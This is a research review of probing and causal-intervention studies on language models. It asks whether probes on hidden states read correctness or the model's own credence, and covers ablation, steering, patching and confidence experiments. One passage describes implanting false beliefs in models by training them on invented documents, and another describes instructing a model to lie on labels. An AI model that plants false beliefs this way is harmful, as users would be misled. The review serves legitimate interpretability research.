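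An external probe can have an advantage over a self-probe precisely because the self-probe reads the model's confidence. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines wrong answers that a model gives consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. Detectors that used only the model's own hidden states did poorly on these errors, and adding a probe on a second model's states improved the results. The second model often doesn't share the mistake. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. A probe that reads Qwen's confidence should miss those errors when Qwen is confident, but Llama's hidden states can reveal them.

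## Cases where the model's judgement and the truth disagree

A probe that reads credence should score a wrong answer high if the model believes it, and a right answer low if the model doubts it. A probe that only predicts accuracy should instead score that wrong answer low and that right answer high.

Ordinary test sets contain too few misjudged answers to affect a probe's score much. Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, then judges them all, endorsing 550 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. A probe that read only endorsement would separate right from wrong with an AUC of 0.90, about as well as the better correctness probes. On the 100 answers that the model misjudges, its AUC would be 0, because it would score every wrong answer above every right one. A probe that read truth would have an AUC of 1 on both the full set and those 100 answers.

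Herrmann and Levinstein explain that test sets look like this because researchers need claims whose truth is settled. On such claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online. They recommend starting with beliefs that are probably true and leave systematically false ones as a harder task for later. That task requires evidence of the model's beliefs that is independent of the probe.

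### Crossing correctness with self-judgement

Lu got this evidence by asking the model. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a given film character, eight times each. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and asked the same model whether it believed the answer was correct. The relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave the self-judgement. Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. This gives four kinds of answer:

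| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

One model endorsed 197 as the answer to 14 × 14, so this wrong answer belongs in cell C. Cell B holds correct answers that the model rejected. B should score above C if a direction in the hidden states follows correctness, and below C if it follows the model's own judgement.

Lu recorded the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the question about belief, and averaged it within each cell. Writing μ for these averages, the three directions are:

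mixed = μ(A) − μ(D)

self-judgement = ½ [(μ(A) − μ(B)) + (μ(C) − μ(D))]

correctness = ½ [(μ(A) − μ(C)) + (μ(B) − μ(D))]

The self-judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction compares correct with incorrect answers while holding the model's judgement fixed. The mixed direction is the sum of the two, and is roughly what a researcher would get from a data set in which the model's judgement is nearly always right.

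Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for endorsed answers and −2 for rejected ones. The mixed direction is then (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), and the average scores along it are:

| Cell | Average hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| B: right, rejected | (1, −2) | 2 − 8 = −6 |
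| C: wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −2 − 8 = −10 |

The wrong answers that the model judges correct score 12 points higher than the right answers that it judges wrong. In general, this gap equals the squared length of the self-judgement direction minus the squared length of the correctness direction, which here is 16 − 4. Which group scores higher therefore depends on whether self-judgement or correctness is associated with the larger difference in the hidden states.

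In this example, the first entry perfectly predicts whether an answer is right, but the mixed direction ranks C above B. A logistic regression trained on enough answers from all four cells could learn to use the first entry alone. Lu's results concern directions built from averages, so they don't rule out a better correctness probe on the same hidden states.

### Which variable the directions follow

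Lu fitted each direction on one subject and tested it on the B and C answers from the other. A fourth direction, the "correctness-only" contrast, is the average hidden state for all right answers minus the average for all wrong ones, regardless of self-judgement. The table gives AUCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness-only: C above B | Self-judgement: C above B | Correctness: B above C |
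|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
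| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The correctness-only contrast, which Lu fitted with correctness labels alone, still ranked endorsed errors above rejected right answers in all eight tests. The method doesn't guarantee this ranking. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its right maths answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so the averages for right and wrong answers differ only moderately in self-judgement. With those proportions, the correctness-only direction in the worked example would be about (2, 0.73), and B, the rejected right answer, would score above C, the endorsed error. The real models gave the opposite order, which suggests that their hidden states differ much more with self-judgement than with correctness.

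The self-judgement direction ranked the answers as expected in every test. The correctness direction had an AUC below 0.5 in every test, and seven of the eight 95% intervals excluded 0.5. On new questions from the subject Lu fitted it on, its AUC was also below 0.5 in seven of eight cases, ranging from 0.219 to 0.483. The exception was Llama on maths, at 0.693.

Lu also compared answers to the same question across all four cells. Scores along the transferred correctness direction rose both when an answer was right and when the model endorsed it, but the effect of endorsement was two to four times as large. Some information about correctness therefore carries over from one subject to the other, and the direction doesn't point towards falsehood. The AUC falls below 0.5 on B and C answers because the two effects oppose each other there and the effect of endorsement is larger. This pattern could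 arise if correctness and endorsement shift the hidden state along overlapping directions.

### Controls and limits

The difference between the self-judgement and correctness directions remained in all eight tests when Lu fitted the directions on differences between two answers to the same question, which controls for the question's difficulty, and when Lu adjusted for the answer's length and probability. Random directions and shuffled labels did not reproduce it. The directions fitted on maths and films gave the same pattern on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, with AUCs of 0.544 to 0.823 for self-judgement and 0.206 to 0.487 for correctness.

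To check whether the self-judgement direction merely detects a readiness to say "Yes", Lu repeated the multiple-choice tests with the letters X and Y in place of "Yes" and "No", swapping which letter meant "correct". The direction still did better in all 16 comparisons, though four of the intervals included zero because two of the models rejected very few right answers.

OLMo attempted 5,549 maths problems, of which 1,584 yielded both a right and a wrong answer, and only 362 passed the confidence filter. Because the selection is so narrow, the results don't show how often judgement and truth conflict in ordinary use. The filter also removed every judgement between 0.3 and 0.7, so the main tests show that the direction separates firm endorsement from firm rejection, but not that it rises gradually between them, as a credence should.

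Self-judgement may also not measure credence at all. Lu acknowledges that it may reflect familiarity, fluency, endorsement or commitment. On the film questions, the rejected right answers had a higher average token probability than the endorsed wrong ones in all four models, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.69. The models' first-order confidence therefore conflicted with their later verdicts, and the self-judgement direction matched the verdicts. If output probabilities are the model's credences, this direction measures something else.

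Lu didn't change any hidden states, so the study can't show whether the information at the answer token causes the later verdict or only accompanies it.

### Errors that look like correct recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by how the model produced them. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and it answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the position where the model answers, and measured how much the output probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift exceeded the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

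A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace makes an associated error, because it has learned a strong link between him and the city. If the model has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston and wrongly guesses that she was born in Portland, the error is unassociated.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUCs for Llama:

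| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Output probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On Mistral 7B, the probe at the last token reached 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. The hidden states in a late layer of Llama showed a similar pattern, with unassociated errors forming their own cluster and associated errors mixed in with right answers.

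Associated errors resemble right answers partly because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the name about as much as right answers do. Cheang and colleagues accept this for the attention results. But they reply that corrupting the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which played no part in the sorting, also affected both groups similarly.

Unassociated errors were also more common for less famous people. They made up 94% of answers about the least popular people and 34% of answers about the most popular, for whom another 52% of answers were right and 14% were associated errors. Page views alone detect unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.87, so a probe could come close to 0.93 by recognising famous names.

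Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline to answer. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new prompts that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on prompts it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised its refusal rate on new prompts of that kind to only 33%. The model could learn to decline when it had nothing to recall, but training did little to make it decline when it recalled something false.

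### No truth signal, or a sincere mistake

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether what it recalls is true. This counts against using a probe as a truth detector, especially on well-known subjects, where associated errors are most common. The probe's AUC of 0.69 could reflect a weak truth signal, though part of it could come from differences between the four kinds of question.

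We would expect the same results if the model sincerely believed its associated errors. Someone who misremembers a friend's birthday can't detect the mistake from how sure she feels, because she is just as sure of the birthdays she remembers correctly. Llama gave associated errors about the same output probability as right answers and, after training, declined both about equally often. A probe that read Llama's credence should fail to separate the errors from the right answers.

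Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the strength of such associations. They trained small models on profiles of invented people whose surnames determined attributes such as birth city with probability ρ. As ρ rose towards 0.9, linear probes and measures of output uncertainty became much worse at detecting false answers. The researchers regard this as a failure of detection. But when ρ is 0.9, someone who knows only a person's surname should have a credence of at least 0.9 in the matching city. That credence will be just as high in the exceptions, where the matching city is wrong, so measuring it could not identify those errors.

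They found a similar decline in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The detectors did worse when the things named in a question and its answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia articles.

Philosophers have a reason to count such errors as evidence of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, according to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A state that can be false, as a belief can, must therefore do more than carry information. If a wrong answer puts the model into the state that usually accompanies right answers, and the model then treats the answer as right, a false representation would explain its behaviour.

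*Representation in large language models* objects that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own. An internal state that resembles the one behind correct answers is therefore only a possible false belief until researchers show what it does.

Cheang and colleagues never asked the models whether they believed their answers, so the associated errors might reflect strong recall that the models don't treat as a reason for confidence. Lu did ask, but didn't examine how the models produced their errors. Asking Lu's question after the associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' study would show whether the models endorse those errors as often as their correct answers.

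### False beliefs produced by training

Researchers can also create conflict cases by teaching a model something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true. One such claim was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained models generally used these claims in other tasks and defended them in debate, which is independent evidence that they believed them.

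Slocum and colleagues then trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted claims. For most kinds of claim, the probe usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false. It did so less often for absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. If the probe tracked the truth, implanting the claims would not have changed its classifications. The probe might class a false claim as true because repeated exposure has made the claim familiar to the model, but this explains less well why it also classed the real fact as false.

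Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test and got more mixed results. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, trained probes to tell the two apart, and tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model does not necessarily disbelieve the claims that a probe detects as false. One of their probes relied partly on how normal a claim seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

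Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a method that requires no truth labels. They translated hidden states from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false claim, but not when a model trained on that claim processed it. They still appeared in a model trained on a different false claim, so the training had not suppressed such words in general. Sutradhar and Roger made this measurement because training can teach a model to say that it believes something, so behaviour alone can't prove belief.

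A probe classing a claim as true can't prove that the model believes it. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, their ordinary truth probe again tended to class the claim as true and the real fact as false. But the models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it.

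## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe reads

To find out whether a direction like Lu's self-judgement direction causes the model's verdicts or only accompanies them, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### A variable that is readable but unused

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that shows the difference between decodable and used information. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and combines them into an output:

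hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

Suppose x is a confidence of 0.2 and the output determines whether the network answers a question. Probes on the first and third units both read x perfectly. If we set the first unit to 0.9, the output stays at 0.2 because that unit has no path to it. Setting the third unit to 0.9 changes the output to 0.9. The two units hold the same value unless we intervene, so we can't tell from the probes' accuracy which unit the network uses. A correctness probe on a language model could likewise be reading a copy that nothing later in the model depends on.

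### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation removes part of a hidden state, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. Researchers remove a single direction by subtracting the hidden state's component along it. If the model's behaviour changes, that behaviour depended on something they removed.

In steering, researchers add a vector v, scaled by a chosen strength α, while the model runs:

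h′ = h + αv

If behaviour changes steadily with α, the direction can influence it. The model may still not use that direction in ordinary operation.

Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving a model's internal values as it reads "The Louvre is in" and pasting some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the pasted values carry information about the landmark. To swap only what a probe reads, researchers can patch along a single direction v of length 1, from trial A into trial B:

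h′(B) = h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B)) v

For confidence, A and B could be two trials in which the model gives the same answer but the probe's outputs differ. Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap, choosing those that make the output change as if the variable of interest had changed.

Copying a state from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a state from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether the original state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring either one repairs the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both components, corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't help.

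Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular state. Suppose a misleading note in the prompt raises the rate at which a model declines to answer from 20% to 60%. Researchers then keep the note but hold the probed state at the value it had without the note. If the rate falls to 30%, three quarters of the note's effect depended on that state. Path patching is a finer version that changes only what one component passes to another. It can distinguish a state that transmits an effect from one that only amplifies an effect arriving by another route.

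### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test probes on BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the hidden states, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier beat guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. The table covers four of their six properties, in a version of the test where BERT could see the word it had to predict.

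| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

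A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies to only one part of the network.

Removing an equal number of random directions shows how much damage comes from removing that many directions of any kind. For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. That result is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular.

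As Barez and colleagues note, the method also assumes that researchers can remove one property without removing others. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its final step. Word prediction recovered fully with the set of 12 part-of-speech classes and almost fully, to 92.7%, with the set of 45. It recovered only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing those had also removed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* proposes newer methods that should remove less unrelated information.

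### How interventions mislead

An intervention can succeed by putting the model into a state that never occurs naturally. In the three-unit network, the second unit is always 0, but it is connected to the output. A probe along the direction that combines the first two units equally reads x perfectly because of the first unit. Patching along this direction from a run where x is 0.9 into one where x is 0.2 changes the hidden state to (0.55, 0.35, 0.2). The output becomes 2 × 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.9, as intended, yet the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is still 0.2. The patch used the difference in the first unit between the two runs to activate the second unit, and this changed the output.

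Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model had to identify which of two people received something. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the whole layer didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that had no path to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%, even though that part has no effect by itself. The same test barely changed the effect of a direction in the hidden state after that layer, so that direction passed.

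Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that three common intervention methods all push hidden states outside their natural range. This can be harmless if the shift does not affect later layers. But they also built a small network in which adding the difference between two class averages, a vector researchers often use for steering, flips a decision by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

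It is hard to tell from the edited state alone whether this has happened. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models so that they would know which interventions succeeded only because of those pathways. On a pronoun task, these interventions tended to leave the hidden state closer to natural states than the other interventions did. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of optimised search on a grammar task. Checking for such units can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so these rates may be too low.

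A steering vector may also mix several variables. The difference between average hidden states for right and wrong answers can include question difficulty, the fame of the people mentioned and the model's endorsement of its answer. If steering along this vector makes the model hedge less, any of these could be the cause. Random vectors of the same length control only for the size of the disturbance. A better comparison is a vector for difficulty or endorsement with correctness held fixed. Patching has a similar problem, because it transfers everything that differs between the two trials along the chosen direction.

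Redundancy can hide a real effect when researchers ablate part of a model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups replace about 70% of the lost effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the compensation is usually partial and varies widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. A model can also hold the same information in several directions. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one vector reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing that direction did not completely erase information about the language from the hidden states.

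### Separating a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can mix variables, so some researchers first break hidden states into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each direction d is called a feature, and f is how active it is on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises activity, so most values of f are zero. One published autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, whose hidden states have 3,584 entries, has 16,384 features per layer. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, but the training doesn't guarantee it. They ablate a feature by subtracting its term f × d from the hidden state.

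Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used these features to study a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUC of 0.98. They asked the model to label each statement "True" or "False" but instructed it to answer incorrectly. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between the two words was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

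Ablating 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the model's outputs, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating equally large sets flipped 6% when the features were only on the probe's list and 1% when they were chosen at random. The next table gives averages over five repetitions, with 16 features per set. The last column is the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features ablated | Outputs flipped | Change in probe score |
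|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many outputs. This is partly because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.8 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.08 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 3 adds 0.6. Features chosen by both measures had the largest effect in the table, so the probe does help locate features the model uses.

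Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of outputs, so the model uses at least some of what the probe reads. The contrast between shared and probe-only features is also weaker on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to rank the features (12.2% against 8.5%). They tested one model at one layer.

The direction of the flips makes it doubtful that these features carry the model's belief. The model was instructed to lie about 800 statements, and ablating the shared features changed 86 of its answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". If the model had used these features to judge that a statement was true, weakening them should have made it take more statements to be false, and so lie by answering "True" more often. The flips fit better with features that favour the word "True". This inference is uncertain because the model followed the instruction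 poorly, answering "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation.

### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for features associated with uncertainty and features associated with error. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities over the four options, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability. They labelled the lowest-entropy quarter of questions confident and the highest-entropy quarter uncertain, and left out the rest.

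They classed a feature as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. Mixed features met both conditions. In Llama, they found 700 features that met only the first condition, 255 that met only the second and 102 mixed features. They then suppressed features at the last token.

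Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10.2 points, with the largest drops in the last layers. Patel and colleagues conclude that these features are essential. But removing a confidence signal should mainly change when the model hedges or declines to answer. The drop in accuracy suggests that some of these features also help select the answers.

Suppressing incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. Of the 137 suppressed in Llama, 68% had nearly zero effect, and the average change was −0.03 points. These features were also poor predictors of correctness, with AUCs near chance, so a correctness probe would gain little from them, and they are not a clear case of information that is decodable but unused. The category is also unstable, because only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in it when the researchers split the questions at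 the median entropy instead. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be chance findings.

The mixed features matter more for confidence probes. Three of them from one layer predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.81 for output entropy. Patel and colleagues selected 55 mixed features that each reduced entropy without reducing accuracy when suppressed alone, then suppressed them all together on new questions. Llama's average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, while its accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Suppressing random features that passed the same selection changed neither entropy nor accuracy by much. Suppressing features selected only for lowering entropy cut accuracy by 10.8 points.

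Some features that predict correctness also affect how the model spreads probability over its answers, and suppressing them can make the model much more certain without making it much more accurate. This is the best evidence among these studies that a correctness probe could be reading something tied to the model's own uncertainty. However, the evidence only covers output probabilities in multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues didn't check whether the suppression also changes the model's stated confidence or the risks it takes.

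### What three interventions show about a correctness direction

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied correctness probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They supplied right and wrong answers to the TruthfulQA questions, rather than having the models write their own, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer. Probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Probes trained on compressed hidden states did best with only two to eight dimensions. The researchers don't identify what those dimensions represent. They may include several correlates of correctness, since a credence in one answer is a single number.

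Cho and colleagues then used three interventions, each of which they say supports a different claim. In the first, they steered the models while the models wrote their own answers. On Qwen2-7B, the share of wrong answers was 56% without steering, 61% at the strongest negative setting and 52% at the strongest positive one, a range of 9.1 points. Steering along random directions changed the share by less than one point. Steering five other models gave similar results. This shows that the direction can affect the answers, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses.

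Second, they erased the correctness direction in five models, and probes then performed at chance. They describe the direction as necessary, but they measured the probe's AUC rather than the model's behaviour. In the three-unit network, setting the first unit to zero would also reduce a probe on that unit to chance, without changing the output. Erasure therefore shows that they found the linearly readable information, not that the model's output depends on it.

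The third intervention Cho and colleagues tried, distributed alignment search, swapped 1 to 32 dimensions between right and wrong answers. It worked best with one to five dimensions in the five models they tested. They regard it as the only one of the three interventions that limits the size of the causal signal. But they report the outcome as an AUC for predicted correctness, which again doesn't measure what the model goes on to write.

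The remaining evidence about behaviour comes from steering, which makes the model's answers more accurate. We would not expect this effect from raising a credence, because greater confidence in an answer should make someone readier to act on it without making the answer more likely to be true. The steering direction may instead favour accurate content over popular misconceptions, or a more cautious style.

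### Detecting an error that may not cause the failure

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested five models on multi-step arithmetic problems. One of the five was a version of another with extended reasoning. In some versions of the problems, they replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe detected whether the context contained such an error with an AUC above 0.98 in every model, but the same probe could not predict whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53). The four models without extended reasoning never hedged.

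Goel and colleagues also had models redo the step before the one where the probe raised an alarm. The share of problems with errors that set off the probe fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise to match. They conclude that what the probe reads need not be the immediate cause of the wrong answers. They changed the text rather than the hidden states, and claim only that the error is decodable.

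The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it appears. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without any inserted error, and the errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, so even a perfect repair could have restored only those few points. The probe was also trained to detect whether the context contained an error, not whether the model's answer was correct. A model might represent an earlier figure as wrong without having any particular credence in its final answer.

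### What a null or a positive result implies

A null result applies only to the direction, layer, position and steering strengths the researchers tried, and to the behaviour they measured. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) states these limits unusually clearly. One model never answered truthfully under small amounts of steering along a truth direction, in 1,000 trials at each strength, which puts the effect below 0.3 percentage points. But the largest of these shifts was at most 8.6% of the hidden state's typical length. The model never answered truthfully without steering either, so the test could detect only an increase.

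Even where a site does affect behaviour, steering may fail to show it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports a site with a verified causal role where the effect of steering grew steadily with its strength but never became large enough to produce the behaviour. A null result is more convincing if another vector works at the same site, if the behaviour had room to change in both directions, and if the researchers also edited later layers that might hold a copy of the value. Experiments on stated confidence have found positions where a probe can read confidence but steering has no effect. With good controls, such a result is good evidence that the model doesn't use the value at that position, though its credence could be elsewhere.

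A positive result shows that changing the model's activations along the probe's direction can affect its output. This supports the claim that the probe reads credence only if the model's behaviour changes in a way that a change in credence would explain.

Researchers could test whether a model uses the confidence a probe reads by comparing two trials in which it answers "Canberra", one with a decoded confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. They would patch the lower value into the first trial. If the model has been told to answer only when it is at least 80% sure, it should now decline. If it has been told that 50% is enough, it should still answer "Canberra". If the patch instead increased a general tendency to refuse, the model would decline more often under both instructions, and if it altered a signal about content, the answer might change. The probe's 0.6 may not correspond to a credence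 of 0.6, so the model could switch to declining at a different threshold, but a lower credence should still make it decline under demanding instructions before lenient ones.

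## Experiments on stated confidence and hedging

If a model has a credence in its answer, that credence should affect the confidence it states. Changing the credence should then change the stated confidence, even if the answer stays the same.

### A confidence signal at the token after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a variable in Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers. The model answered 77% of their trivia questions correctly. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt and asked the model to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71.

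The two tokens that matter most in this prompt are the line break directly after the answer and the final colon, where the model gives its rating. The request for a rating comes after the line break, and the model's processing at each token can use only the text up to that point. If the rating depends on a confidence signal at the line break, the model must have computed that signal before it read the request.

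Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between the 25 answers the model was most confident in and the 25 it was least confident in. All 50 answers were right, so the vector can't just encode correctness, though it may partly encode question difficulty. Adding it at the line break raised the confidence ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. We would expect this order if the model stores a confidence signal at the line break and later copies it to the colon.

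Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first token. Yet probes could decode stated confidence at both positions, and at the second they explained about 20% of its variance. The ratings didn't depend on the information the probes decoded at either position.

The null results also help to rule out the possibility that the edits changed the ratings merely by disturbing the model. Kumaran and colleagues describe all their edits as within the natural range, but their stronger steering was slightly outside it. Steered and original states at the line break had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. For 95% of natural pairs, the similarity was at least 0.998. However, edits of about the same size at the next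 token did not change the ratings, and weaker steering at the line break did.

In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which hid the answer from the model. The model's confidence ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none.

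They also swapped hidden states at the line break between questions. When a high-confidence trial received the state from a low-confidence one, the rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had less effect. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the swapped state must carry something that influences the rating. This could be an assessment of the answer or a signal that the other question was hard.

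Finally, Kumaran and colleagues traced the signal's route by blocking attention between some tokens. They used a short prompt to ask the model for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% | none above the control |
| Colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |
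| Colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The model therefore seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the result when it gives its rating. But most ratings did not change under any of these blocks, so the information must also reach the rating by other routes. In the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the many tokens in between also carried the signal.

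The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on maths and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swaps at the line break also worked, but replacing the hidden state with an average did not disrupt the ratings. Confidence could also be decoded from the model's written reasoning, especially near its end, so the confidence information at the colon may have come from that reasoning.

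### What the signal adds to output probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average and minimum. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that stated confidence comes from a second-order evaluation of the answer, not from the probabilities that produced it. Steering failed at the token that produces the answer, which supports this conclusion.

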